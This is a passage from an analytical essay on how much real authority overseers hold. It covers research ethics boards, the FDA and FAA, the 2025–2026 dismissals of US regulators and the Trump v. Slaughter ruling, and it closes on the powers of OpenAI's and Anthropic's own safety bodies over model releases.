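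Fairness does not clearly matter more to researchers than expertise. In *Performance of IRBs in China*, a survey that used similar questions, researchers rated the importance of fair procedure in an ideal board at 6.23 out of 7, competence at 6.22, absence of bias at 6.26 and outreach at 6.13. The scores are close because people asked about an ideal board tend to want everything. A better survey would make them choose, for example, between a courteous board that knows little about their field and a brusque one that knows it well.

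The Chinese researchers also gave their actual boards an average of 5.80, which suggests little resentment. Even in the United States, Klitzman reports, researchers generally accept that somebody should review the ethics of their work, but they complain that boards are bureaucratic and fuss over unimportant details. Because most of them object to how the boards do the job rather than to ethics review itself, the boards are a milder test of illegitimacy than their reputation suggests.

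In *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006), a trade newsletter article, Koocher said that there are always a few arrogant researchers, but that most people get angry when a board delays, seems unresponsive, gives ambiguous feedback or objects without a clear basis. He had once proposed asking seriously ill adolescents, with their permission, whether they ever worried about dying. A doctor on the board said that you could not ask children such things, and other members began to have doubts. The board let the study go ahead after Koocher's team pointed out that hundreds of children had already answered the question with no reported ill effects.

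That board changed its mind after hearing evidence, but researchers have few options when their board does not. Klitzman notes that people can complain to higher authorities about a police officer, but researchers have no established system of appeals. Boards also disagree with one another about identical studies, which makes a refusal look like bad luck.

### How board members see their own power

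Klitzman interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of boards at 34 US institutions, for about two hours each. Many said they had little or no power. One administrator said that if a study was designed according to the regulations, "then it's not a matter of power". She added that researchers could walk into her office without an appointment, and that the board could not use its agenda to punish a doctor who had been rude. Klitzman argues that the regulations leave a lot to interpretation, and that interpreting them is a form of power.

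Another chair said her board could stop a study, but "we've never done that". As with presidential vetoes, we can infer little about the board's influence from how often it uses this power. She mostly reviewed low-risk social science, so there may have been nothing to stop. But boards routinely send studies back for changes, and one member said the faculty had learned to be strategic and avoid vulnerable groups. Nobody could study schoolyard bullying by simply watching it, the member said, so people did not study children. Some of those studies may have deserved to be abandoned, but the board never had to judge them.

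These boards' formal authority did not by itself prevent conflict with researchers. One interviewee said that researchers gave the board less trouble because its chair also ran their department. At another institution, researchers blamed the board for delays that the chair thought came mostly from other offices, such as the contracts office. Managers there could not overrule the board, but they responded by sending some studies to a commercial one.

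The interviews are limited because Klitzman spoke only to the boards' side. He inferred some of the members' misjudgments about researchers from the published complaints. In a later paper, *From anonymity to “open doors”* (2012), Klitzman found that boards varied widely in how they dealt with these tensions, from remaining distant and anonymous to doing what some called "PR work".

### Evasion

Keith-Spiegel and Koocher's *The IRB paradox* (2005) argues that a board can encourage misconduct by being too protective. A researcher who feels unjustly treated feels entitled to deceive the board, and the board will rarely find out. This is the main danger of relying on a veto that people resent, because the board sees a written plan before the study starts but usually little of what happens in the laboratory.

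Scientists gave Keith-Spiegel and Koocher examples of researchers evading their ethics boards. One investigator began collecting data before the board had approved her study because she thought its reviews took too long. Others padded their applications with boring details and left out the controversial parts. Another gathered most of her data as ordinary classroom assignments so that it did not look like research. In the worst case, a man whose study was still not approved after two appeals submitted a paper with invented data and reported that his procedures had met the board's requirements.

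These anecdotes show how researchers can get around a board, but not how many do, and some of the storytellers may have been excusing something they would have done under any board. In a survey published in *Nature* (Martinson, Anderson and de Vries, 2005), 0.3 per cent of 3,247 US scientists with federal health funding admitted ignoring major aspects of the rules on human subjects in the previous three years, and 7.6 per cent admitted circumventing minor ones. The true rates among people who study human subjects are probably higher, because some respondents did no such research and people underreport their own misconduct. Still, the gap between the two figures is what one would expect if the veto deters open defiance but leaves plenty of room for minor evasions.

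Whether unfair treatment causes the evasion is a separate question. Keith-Spiegel planned an experiment on part of this question, according to a summary of her research grant on Grantome. Participants would read about a researcher who broke the rules after being treated fairly or unfairly by a board, then judge how serious the offence was. Even a clear result would only have shown that people sympathise with the offender, not that they would break the rules themselves.

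A resented safety overseer should probably worry more about quiet evasion than about open defiance. An engineer who thinks a safety review is pointless can describe a new system as a minor update to an old one, or run the risky test before she files the form, and the overseer's records would still show full compliance.

### Johns Hopkins, 2001

Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died in June 2001 after inhaling hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The university's ethics board had approved the study. The lead researcher's search of the medical literature went back only to the 1970s and missed older reports that the chemical could damage the lungs.

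On 19 July the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) suspended nearly all federally funded research on human subjects at Hopkins, more than 2,000 studies. It made exceptions for patients who would be harmed if their studies stopped. Among other failings, the board had not properly discussed most studies at its meetings. Hopkins, then the largest recipient of grants from the National Institutes of Health, called the order unwarranted and precipitous but obeyed it.

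The office lifted the suspension within days, about as quickly as OpenAI's board took back Altman, but it did so because Hopkins had agreed to a plan of correction. Hopkins had to review its studies again, many of them before they could resume. The office kept its powers and got the changes it wanted, even though Hopkins thought the office was behaving outrageously. Few cases support the power view so clearly. Hopkins could not quickly move its research to another country, and no other funder could replace the federal government.

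That forceful intervention came from the regulator, though, not the ethics board. The board had an unquestioned right to reject the hexamethonium study, but this was of little use because it lacked the information, and perhaps the time, to recognise the danger.

### Where the boards' reach ends

To find out whether emotions spread online, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. It showed some of them fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones, without asking them first. A scientific journal published the results in June 2014, with two co-authors who had worked on them at Cornell University, and there was an outcry. Davis, writing on the blog of PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research ethics, cited the experiment as an example of how the internet is making research by deception more common.

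No ethics board had approved the experiment in advance. Cornell's board had concluded that it did not need to review the experiment, because Facebook had run it and the Cornell researcher had seen only the results. Facebook did not need a board's approval either, because it was a private company using its own money and was not testing a drug or a medical device. The journal's editors published a statement of concern but noted that the Common Rule had not applied to Facebook. The company later set up an internal review of its research, staffed by its own employees.

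If a university had tried the same thing with a federal grant, it would have needed a board's approval, or at least a formal waiver of consent. Whether a board has a veto depends on who funds a study and what the product is, and has little to do with how many people the study affects. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that the rule also excludes research on information that researchers cannot readily trace to a person, and suggests that Congress may want to consider whether the protections are adequate when researchers use people's private information to develop AI applications. A company can train a powerful model on such data without ethics board review.

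### Boards that sponsors pay

In research ethics, an "independent" board is one that does not belong to an institution that conducts or sponsors research. Many are businesses that charge for their reviews, so drug companies often choose and pay the board that reviews their trials. The same conflict of interest weakened Gujarat's auditors.

Independent boards made up about 2 per cent of the roughly 2,300 boards in GAO's review. But the share of investigational drug studies they reviewed rose from 25 per cent in 2012 to 48 per cent in 2021, when they overtook university boards for the first time. The pandemic may have exaggerated the last part of the rise by closing university laboratories. Two companies, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92 per cent of the drug studies that went to independent boards in 2021. Private equity firms had built both companies by buying smaller boards.

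The main attraction of independent boards is speed. Two independent boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from application to final approval, compared with about 18 weeks at two boards that belonged to institutions. Four boards are far too few for a reliable estimate, but most of the experts GAO consulted also described independent boards as efficient. These boards meet more often and can pay their members.

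Most of those experts also worried that an emphasis on profit or speed might make boards owned by private equity less attentive to possible harm. In 2009, GAO had tested independent boards undercover by sending three of them a plan for testing a made-up medical device. One approved it and later closed. The investigators also registered a fictitious ethics board with the government.

Another conflict comes from the other services these companies sell. WCG earns more from helping drug companies to run trials than from reviewing them, according to *Private Equity Tightens Oversight of Drug Research Ethics*, an investigation carried by World Trade Scanner. In a 2021 filing, WCG denied having a conflict of interest and said its commercial interests were separate from its ethics reviews. Advarra said it had strong safeguards and recommended changes to the vast majority of the plans it received.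 The boards that GAO interviewed described precautions such as forbidding members to own shares in the company and keeping sales staff out of meetings. These precautions deal with members' personal interests, but the company still needs repeat business from its clients.

There is also a reasonable case for outside boards. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues that an outside board does not answer to the university's leaders, so a powerful professor cannot pressure it. It may also review hundreds of trials of a type that a university board sees once a year. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks that neither model is perfect but that private equity raises special concerns, because investors' interests may diverge from those of the research subjects (Penn Medicine). Both kinds of board depend on somebody with an interest in approval.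 A university can pressure its board but cannot easily dismiss it for one refusal, whereas a drug company can take its next trial to another board.

Nobody has shown which kind of board protects people better. Inspections could help answer this, but OHRP aimed for only three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133. The FDA later found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5 per cent of the boards it had picked for inspection. The agency now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years, according to GAO.

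### Are the boards needless?

Critics have called the system broken, and the legal scholar Philip Hamburger has argued that it amounts to unconstitutional censorship. On practical grounds, critics argue that boards delay useful research, which harms sick people. They argue that because different boards reach different decisions on the same study, some of those decisions must rest on something other than its ethics. They also say that much of what boards review, such as interviews with willing adults, poses little danger, and that after fifty years neither OHRP nor the FDA had assessed how well the boards protect people.

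The last point is the most damaging, and GAO confirmed it. Protection is hard to measure, because the studies that would have hurt people never took place and boards are only one of several safeguards. Defenders of the boards usually point this out, but it would be equally true of a useless system. GAO listed some feasible tests, such as sending boards mock applications with known flaws. HHS consulted experts on the options in 2023 and 2024 but did not adopt any new approach.

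The revised Common Rule, in force since 2019, partly meets the complaint about harmless research by exempting more low-risk studies from review and removing the yearly check on many others. Disagreement between boards is a reason for a single review of each study and a right of appeal, both of which Klitzman discusses, but a weak reason for abolishing review. In the risky trials, the Tuskegee researcher who withheld penicillin and the Hopkins researcher who missed the old warnings both needed someone to question them, and the Hopkins board failed to do so. Its failure supports giving boards more time and better information at least as well as it supports critics who would call the board useless.

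The case for abolition is therefore weak for early drug trials and fairly strong for surveys and interviews. One organisation covering both has had to defend its record on drug trials, although most of its opponents come from its oversight of surveys and interviews.

### Pressure from Washington

The boards have never lost their veto because of scientists' resentment, but politicians have recently weakened the bodies that support the veto. In the spring of 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the expert committee that had advised the government on protecting research subjects since 2003. It also cut OHRP to about 10 staff, when full staffing would be about 40, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. In a joint statement, *The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP)* (2025), the research-ethics organisations AEREO, PRIM&R, AAHRPP and CARE-Q had urged the administration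 to protect the office, while admitting that most Americans had never heard of it. In July the office lost its director, Molly Klote, who had been in the job for six months. Defino (2025) reported in *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule* that she had been trying to fix problems in the Common Rule.

The cuts were part of a general reduction in the federal workforce, and there is little sign that angry scientists caused them. But few people have heard of OHRP, so it has few defenders. In December 2025 HHS told GAO that the loss of staff was slowing OHRP's work on choosing which boards to inspect. The office, which once shut down research at Hopkins, may now struggle to notice when another shutdown is needed.

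Speed has also become a matter of national competition. In June 2026 HHS published *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan to win back early drug trials from countries such as China and Australia. The FDA intends to require a single board for each multi-site trial, according to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). This would remove duplicate reviews and some of the disagreements between boards. It might also send more work to the commercial boards, which have the most experience of reviewing for many sites at once. The FDA first proposed the rule in 2022, and BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) notes that the formal process can take more than a year.

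HHS is also considering a revision of the Common Rule that would exempt more research from it. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a hostile account in a political newsletter, reports that the government still listed the change as forthcoming in September 2026. None of these proposals would let a university's managers approve a study that its board had rejected, but the veto would apply to fewer studies, and the people who check how boards use it would have less time to do so. The same plan may also give the boards another job, as HHS's inspector general has asked whether they could guard against fraud by reviewing how much trials pay their participants.

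## Does a good reputation protect regulators?

The FDA, which approves medicines for sale in the United States, is far better known than the federal office that oversees research ethics boards. In the 2010 history *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter argues that the FDA's reputation has been the main source of its power and also one of the main limits on that power.

### How reputation becomes power

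A regulator has several audiences, including Congress, the courts, drug companies, doctors, scientists and patients, and each can help or harm it in a different way. Congress controls its budget, for example, while respected scientists can testify for or against it. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter said that earlier writers had oversimplified the FDA by treating it as either purely altruistic or hungry for power.

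Carpenter divides an agency's reputation into four parts. Its performance reputation depends on whether it gets decisions right, and its technical reputation on whether it has the knowledge and methods to do so. Its procedural reputation depends on whether it follows the rules that law and science prescribe. Its moral reputation depends on whether it shows compassion to the people its decisions affect and resists improper influence. An agency can be strong on one of these and weak on another. In the 1980s, cancer and AIDS patients attacked the FDA's moral reputation because the agency made dying people wait for experimental drugs. He thinks their attacks changed the agency's behaviour far more than economists' complaints that new drugs reached Europe first.

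A good reputation supports three kinds of power. Directive power lets the FDA order a company to do something, gatekeeping power lets it keep a drug off the market, and conceptual power lets it define the terms everyone else uses. Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, an essay by a former FDA employee, credits the agency with codifying the phases of clinical trials and settling what "safety" and "efficacy" mean. Companies design their research around these definitions years before they apply for approval, so counting refused drugs leaves out much of the agency's influence.

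Reputation in this sense is broader than perceived legitimacy. A drug company may fear the FDA because the agency's scientists are good at finding mistakes, and still resent the agency's right to decide.

### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. About a month later she received an application from the drug company Merrell to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill. Kelsey recalls in *Autobiographical Reflections* that her supervisors gave it to her because she was the newest reviewer and they expected no trouble. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*.

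Her formal power was weak. The FDA had 60 days to object, and if it missed the deadline the company could start selling. To refuse the drug outright she had to prove that it was unsafe, and Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* points out that she had no data to do so. But she could declare the application incomplete if she gave specific reasons, and Merrell then had to supply more evidence and resubmit it.

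Kelsey used this procedure repeatedly. Merrell had sent about thirty doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than scientific studies. The chemist and the pharmacologist who reviewed the application with her also found gaps. In early 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, knew of the letter but had not mentioned it to her. She reasoned that if a few months of use could injure an adult, nine months of exposure might injure a fetus. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It was unwilling to do more research and offered to print a warning on the label instead.

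Merrell pressed Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, hard to approve thalidomide. The company wanted the drug on sale before Christmas, the best season for sedatives, but missed that Christmas and the next. Joseph Murray, Merrell's representative, thought one of her letters was slightly libellous. In September 1961 Merrell brought in its own clinical investigators to argue for approval, but the criticism of the FDA stopped when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data.

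On 30 November 1961, Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide over a possible link with birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application the following March, so the agency never formally rejected the drug. Waggoner and Lyerly, in *Clinical Trials in Pregnancy and the “Shadows of Thalidomide”*, put the number of affected pregnancies worldwide at more than 10,000. The FDA found about 17 affected children in the United States, and roughly half of their mothers had obtained the drug overseas.

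Most of the others were exposed through Merrell's own trials. The company had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors and told some of them they need not bother much with records. The FDA had known of only thirty or forty of the doctors. Although Kelsey could keep the drug out of pharmacies, she could not control experiments she did not know about.

Kelsey had no record of success before the news from Germany, and she admitted that her objections were largely theoretical. Thalidomide stayed off the market because the procedure let her ask for evidence and because her colleagues also found faults. If the drug had turned out to be harmless, she might have been remembered as the official who denied Americans a good sleeping pill for a year and a half.

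### How vindication enlarged the agency's powers

Senator Estes Kefauver's 1961 bill to strengthen drug regulation was in trouble. FDA historian John Swann says that the industry, the American Medical Association, many researchers and even members of Kefauver's own party opposed it. On 15 July 1962, *The Washington Post* ran a front-page story by Morton Mintz about Kelsey, the "heroine" who had kept a bad drug off the market. The story, as reprinted in *Morton Mintz, NF ’64*, said she had lived with insinuations that she was a "bureaucratic nitpicker".

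Kefauver's staff had leaked the story to help the bill, Asterisk reports. They also suggested Kelsey for a presidential medal, which she received two or three weeks later, in August. Congress passed the bill in October. The FDA could now demand evidence of a drug's effectiveness as well as its safety. Companies had to send the agency their safety data before testing a drug on people, and they had to obtain patients' consent. The law closed the gap that had let Merrell distribute thalidomide so freely.

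The agency had gained power in a similar way before. In 1937 a poisonous medicine, elixir of sulfanilamide, killed over 100 people. The FDA worked hard to recover the remaining bottles, and the next year Congress gave it authority to review drugs for safety before sale. In both cases the FDA already wanted new powers, had allies in Congress and could show that it had acted competently. Carpenter therefore rejects the usual explanation that disasters alone produce regulation.

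The case supports Carpenter's theory, but it also shows how much the effect of a reputation depends on circumstances. Kelsey's fame led to new legal authority because a bill was ready and a senator needed a heroine, and without them it might have brought her only the medal.

### The price of a cautious reputation

An agency famous for stopping a bad drug has a strong reason to keep stopping drugs. *Drug Kingpin*, a critical review of Carpenter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology* by the former FDA official Henry Miller, describes the incentive. A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by delaying a useful one. Suppose a drug would kill ten patients and save a hundred. Newspapers can name the ten who die if the regulator approves it, but nobody can identify the hundred who die if she delays it. Delaying therefore protects her reputation, even though more people die.

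Research on pregnant women is a clear example of such harm. In 1977 the FDA told companies to exclude women who could become pregnant from early trials, a policy it dropped in 1993. Waggoner and Lyerly report that fewer than 10 per cent of the drugs approved since 1980 have enough data to show whether they cause birth defects. The agency and researchers had drawn nearly the opposite lesson to Kelsey, who had objected to thalidomide because nobody had studied it properly in pregnancy and who continued to call for such research.

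Miller's argument is less convincing as an account of the whole agency. Patients' groups now punish the FDA for delay as well, and according to the Asterisk essay, it has been the fastest drug reviewer in the world in recent years. This is partly because the FDA began charging companies for reviewing their applications in 1992, and its workforce more than doubled between 2008 and 2019. But the fees that improved its technical capacity also led people to suspect that it was beholden to the industry, which may have hurt its moral reputation.

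The FDA also gained legal power while losing public trust. In 2000, 61 per cent of Americans thought it did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective. By 2006, after the agency had been slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, only 36 per cent did. Yet Miller points out that Congress expanded the agency's powers during that decade, letting it dictate the wording of drug labels and order further trials after approval. A legislature may strengthen a regulator after a failure if it blames the failure on a lack of authority.

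Success can also fail to protect a regulator's reputation. The FDA authorised Covid-19 vaccines in record time, then suffered one of the sharpest falls in reputation in its history as opinion on vaccines divided along party lines. People's party allegiance affected their view of the agency more than its performance did.

### The aviation regulator and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had such a strong reputation that, for decades, other countries' regulators largely relied on its judgment that an American aircraft was safe. But the FAA authorised employees of manufacturers, including Boeing, to do much of the checking on its behalf. The practice saved money and used engineers who knew the aircraft well. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, estimated that doing everything in-house would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

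Boeing still paid these checkers, so they were in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors. An investigation by the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee, published in September 2020, cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure. The software that contributed to both 737 MAX crashes could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but some of the FAA engineers certifying the aircraft did not know. Shareholders later alleged that Boeing's directors were no better informed about safety.

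After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA told pilots how to respond if the software misfired. Its analysts estimated that without a permanent fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it had found no basis for grounding it. The FAA grounded the fleet on 13 March, hours after Canada.

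The FAA defended itself by saying that it waits for evidence, and it acted when satellite data and wreckage suggested that the two flights had behaved alike. Waiting for evidence is reasonable, but an agency that already expected further crashes had less need to wait for proof of a common cause. Elwell had the legal power to ground the aircraft at any time. The FAA lacked independent information and may also have lacked the will to act. Its good reputation probably made both problems harder to see, because airlines and foreign regulators had little reason to check the work of an agency they trusted.

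The FAA lost much of this deference after the failure. European regulators insisted on reviewing the 737 MAX themselves and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the FAA did. But the FAA kept its legal powers, and Congress strengthened the agency's oversight of manufacturers in December 2020. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, acting faster than it had when other countries trusted it. It also limited Boeing's production, and the company complied.

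### The dismissals of 2025

The events of 2025 tested how well credentials protect experts when the government itself opposes them. Neither the FDA after Vioxx nor the FAA after the crashes had faced a president who wanted to remove its experts.

On 24 January, four days after taking office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who look for waste, fraud and abuse inside federal departments. Some had served under presidents of both parties. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had championed inspectors general for years, asked for an explanation. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight officials who had sued, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

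The FDA's head of vaccines, Peter Marks, was forced out in March despite his leading part in Operation Warp Speed, the programme that developed Covid-19 vaccines and was one of the successes of Trump's first term. According to Asterisk, Marks had coined the programme's name.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices on 9 June. This committee of outside experts had advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since 1964. Kennedy accused it of conflicts of interest and said a clean sweep was necessary to restore public confidence. The members' qualifications were the usual reason to trust them, but further credentials would not have answered a charge that they had conflicts of interest, and Kennedy could remove them in the name of legitimacy.

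The committee also had political support. Before voting to confirm Kennedy, Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a doctor, said Kennedy had promised to keep the committee unchanged. But after the vote, Cassidy had little left to bargain with.

The Senate confirmed Susan Monarez as CDC director in July, and the White House dismissed her on 27 August, after less than a month in the job. She later testified that Kennedy had told her to approve the new committee's recommendations in advance and to dismiss senior vaccine officials without cause. Kennedy disputed her account. Several of the agency's leaders resigned, and staff gathered outside its headquarters to applaud them.

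A staff revolt reversed a dismissal at OpenAI within days, but one at the CDC changed nothing. OpenAI's employees could have taken their work to Microsoft, whereas no other organisation could offer CDC staff the same job with the same legal authority. The departure of CDC staff also harmed the administration much less than a mass departure would have harmed OpenAI. Leaders who distrust an agency may even welcome the resignation of the people who have run it.

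The dismissed experts' reputation still had some effect outside the government. In August the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule, which recommended Covid-19 vaccines for young children when the CDC did not. Several states formed alliances to issue their own advice. The main health insurers' association said its members would keep covering, until the end of 2026, every vaccine the CDC had recommended as of 1 September 2025. The old committee's advice therefore remained in effect for many patients after its members were dismissed. But Kennedy's appointees now held the official role, and in December they voted to stop recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth.

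### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Unlike these officials, members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, were legally protected from dismissal. Since 1914 the law had allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that rule in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, after Franklin D. Roosevelt tried to dismiss a commissioner.

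In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Slaughter was told only that her service did not fit the administration's priorities, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A judge ordered her reinstatement in July, but in September the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while it considered the case. Justice Elena Kagan warned that the president might thereby "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", as quoted in BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

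On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts's reasoning, as summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), runs as follows:

1. The Constitution gives executive power to one person, the president.
2. Anyone else who uses that power must therefore answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them at will.
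3. The FTC uses executive power, because it issues binding rules, judges cases under them and sues in federal court.
4. So Congress cannot protect its commissioners from dismissal.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the dissenters, objected that the Constitution does not specifically address removal and that early Americans disagreed about it. She also noted that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

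The ruling directly removes FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal. Dozens of other commissions have similar rules, and the Congressional Research Service thinks their members now probably serve at the president's pleasure too. Members of at least eight agencies had already sued over their dismissals. NPR reports that Trump has dismissed Democratic members of several agencies, including those that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products such as toys. The Court did not decide what happens to specialised courts such as the Tax Court, or to lower officials appointed by agency heads. Its reasoning concerns the president's powers, so it does not apply to state agencies or the private bodies that some states now authorise to verify AI systems.

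Congress could still take powers back from the agencies or forbid a commission to act unless a minimum number of members are present. It could also require a supermajority vote, so that on a commission divided between the parties, at least one member of the minority would have to agree. These rules make it harder for a president to use an agency, but also harder for the agency to do anything, including stopping a dangerous product. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that a president would probably veto a law that reduced the power he had just gained.

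### Should anyone be able to dismiss an expert?

There is a serious democratic case for the ruling. Regulators make rules that bind people who never voted for them. If a president can dismiss regulators, voters who dislike the rules can at least vote against the president. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as writing that only if the president has this power can officials "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people".

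Expertise is only a partial answer to this argument, because safety decisions depend partly on values. A pharmacologist can estimate how many people a drug will harm and how many it will help, but she can't learn from her training how many deaths from delay are acceptable to avoid one death from a side effect. If nobody can remove her, people who weigh the risks differently have no remedy.

A good reputation can make the problem worse. Disciplining an admired agency is politically damaging, so politicians may supervise it less closely. The agency can also build support among scientists, journalists and patients without going through elected leaders. Although the campaign around Kelsey was in a good cause, the regulator's allies were managing the news to increase its powers.

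However, an elected Congress passed the protections and elected presidents signed them, and they still allowed dismissal for neglect or misconduct. A presidential election is also a blunt way to control a regulator, since a voter who cares about toy safety may care more about taxes. An official who can lose her job for an unwelcome finding has a reason not to report it, which leaves voters with less information about what their president is doing.

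The argument for removability is therefore strongest for officials who set policy for the public and weakest for those who check the person who can dismiss them. An FTC commissioner mostly regulates companies, whereas an inspector general investigates the president's administration. Letting the president remove her at will gives the administration control over its own overseer. A fixed term, with dismissal for published reasons that a court can review, would keep such an official accountable without making her job depend on pleasing the people she investigates.

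### How long reputation lasts on its own

The FDA's commissioner has never had legal protection from dismissal, but for decades after 1962 no president tried to dismantle the agency's expert staff. Congress and the medical profession respected the agency, and a president who attacked it would have annoyed people whose support he needed. Its reputation deterred attacks for as long as the people with power over it cared what its admirers thought.

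Once that stopped being true, a good reputation gave regulators very little protection. Trump dismissed the inspectors general in his first week. Kennedy replaced a 61-year-old committee within four months of becoming secretary. The Asterisk essay estimates that the FDA lost 15 per cent of its employees to cuts, along with many of its most experienced leaders. The essay does not consider the agency's own mistakes the main cause, because Americans had lost trust in institutions of all kinds. If so, a better record might not have protected the agency.

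Legal tenure did not save Slaughter either, so law does not always protect regulators when reputation fails. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is an exception. On the day it ruled against Slaughter, the Supreme Court ruled for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss for alleged misconduct. According to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026), the decision was narrow and was based on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. But the Court also upheld the governors' protection from dismissal without cause, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition".

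The dissenters asked why agencies that influence monetary policy should be the only exception. Whatever the legal answer, the Federal Reserve has advantages that the other agencies lacked. Its governors have 14-year terms, it funds itself from the interest on its investments instead of asking Congress for a budget, and an attack on it can disrupt financial markets within hours. The harm from dismissing a vaccine adviser may not appear for years, when another president may be in office.

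## How much authority do AI companies' own safety bodies have?

AI companies' own safety bodies have no independent income comparable to the Federal Reserve's, and they are too new for anyone to take them for granted. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, chooses most of the company's directors but cannot itself stop the release of a model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, created in 2024, can stop a release but does not choose the company's directors.

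### OpenAI's committee and the attorney general

When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. He left that September, and four outside directors took over: Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, who had kept his board seat after the failed dismissal of Altman in 2023; Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release, but the company had granted that power and could have withdrawn it.

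The authority of OpenAI's safety committee became harder to withdraw in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Because a nonprofit controlled the business, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have challenged the plan in court. California's attorney general agreed not to object and obtained a signed memorandum of understanding. Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum lets the committee require changes to safety procedures, including halting the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Without that power, managers could avoid a halt by lowering the thresholds.

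The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. The committee belongs to the foundation, so the company's managers cannot dismiss its members.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, still makes the first decision on whether the model is safe enough to release. Unlike a study that needs an ethics board's approval, a cleared model appears to go out unless the committee intervenes.

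### What Paul Christiano's appointment adds

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and she told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's stake in the company adds to the temptation, because a halt that lowers the company's value leaves the foundation with less money to give away.

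Kolter sits only on the foundation's board, though he can observe meetings of the company's board. In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board on similar terms, with a non-voting observer role at the company. He once led OpenAI's research on making language models do what people intend, and he was one of Anthropic's first trustees, serving until 2024.

His appointment improves the overseers' information more than it increases their power. He can judge technical claims that most part-time directors have to take on trust, and he can hear the company's directors discuss them, but he has no vote on the company's board and only one vote on the foundation's.

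### Who withheld GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had chosen not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It is not publicly clear whether Altman, the committee or somebody else made the decision. The explanation suggests that the model failed the company's ordinary standard, in which case Altman could have withheld it without the committee, whose distinctive power is to stop a model that meets that standard.

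Altman may also have held the AI model back because he expected the committee to stop it, as a proposer does in Cameron and McCarty's model. The episode therefore doesn't show whether the committee was strong or idle.

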